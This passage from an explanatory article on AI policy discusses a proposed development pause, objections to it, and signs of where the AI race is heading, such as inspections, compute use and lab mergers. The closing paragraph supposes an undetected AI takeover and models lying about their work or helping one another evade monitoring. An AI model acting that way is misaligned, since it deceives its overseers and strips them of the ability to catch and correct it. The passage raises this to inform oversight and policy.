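One commenter doubts that the people likely to win, such as today's political leaders and heads of AI companies, would use the pause well. If they cared more about keeping power than improving the world, a pause could turn into permanent stagnation under their rule. Deadlines would not help much, since a ruler nobody can overrule can cancel them. Another reader objects that demanding a pause today would be simpler and safer. Matolcsi agrees that sooner is better and offers his proposal as a fallback.

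He also expects the victors to be tempted to keep making AI more capable, since that is how they would have grown rich and powerful. Their AI advisers might also repeat the enthusiasm of the people who trained them. His proposal removes one reason for building superintelligence, the fear of a rival, but it relies on the victors' restraint.

### Signs of where things are heading

The clearest sign of a treaty would be Chinese inspectors inside an American data centre. Earlier signs would include government funding for monitoring devices and rules requiring new data centres to be built ready for inspection. Open letters and summit statements are weaker signs because they require little of their signatories. In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the American government to support an international effort to set the pace of automated AI research,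 but the race has continued.

How companies use their chips would show how hard they are racing. In September, Kokotajlo told a Senate subcommittee that the leading laboratories use around half of their computing power for AI research, and proposed cutting this to about 10%. A rising share would suggest that they were prioritizing the race over serving customers.

If the technology is spreading dangerously, open models will keep catching up with the hacking skills of closed models within months of their release, and people with little training will start to carry out attacks that used to require experts. New bans on open models would show that governments were worried, but not whether the bans worked.

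A growing gap between the best company and the second-best would make a seizure of power more likely. So would a merger of the leading laboratories, or an army that bought all its AI from one supplier and let no outsider examine that AI. A merger could also make inspections easier, so it would matter whether the merged project let foreign inspectors in. A lasting balance would look more likely if the lead kept changing and countries caught sabotaging each other's projects backed down without a war.

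An AI takeover might not show up in any of these measures, as it goes unnoticed at first in *AI 2027*. The best evidence would probably come from inside the companies, if auditors found that models were lying about their work or helping one another evade monitoring.
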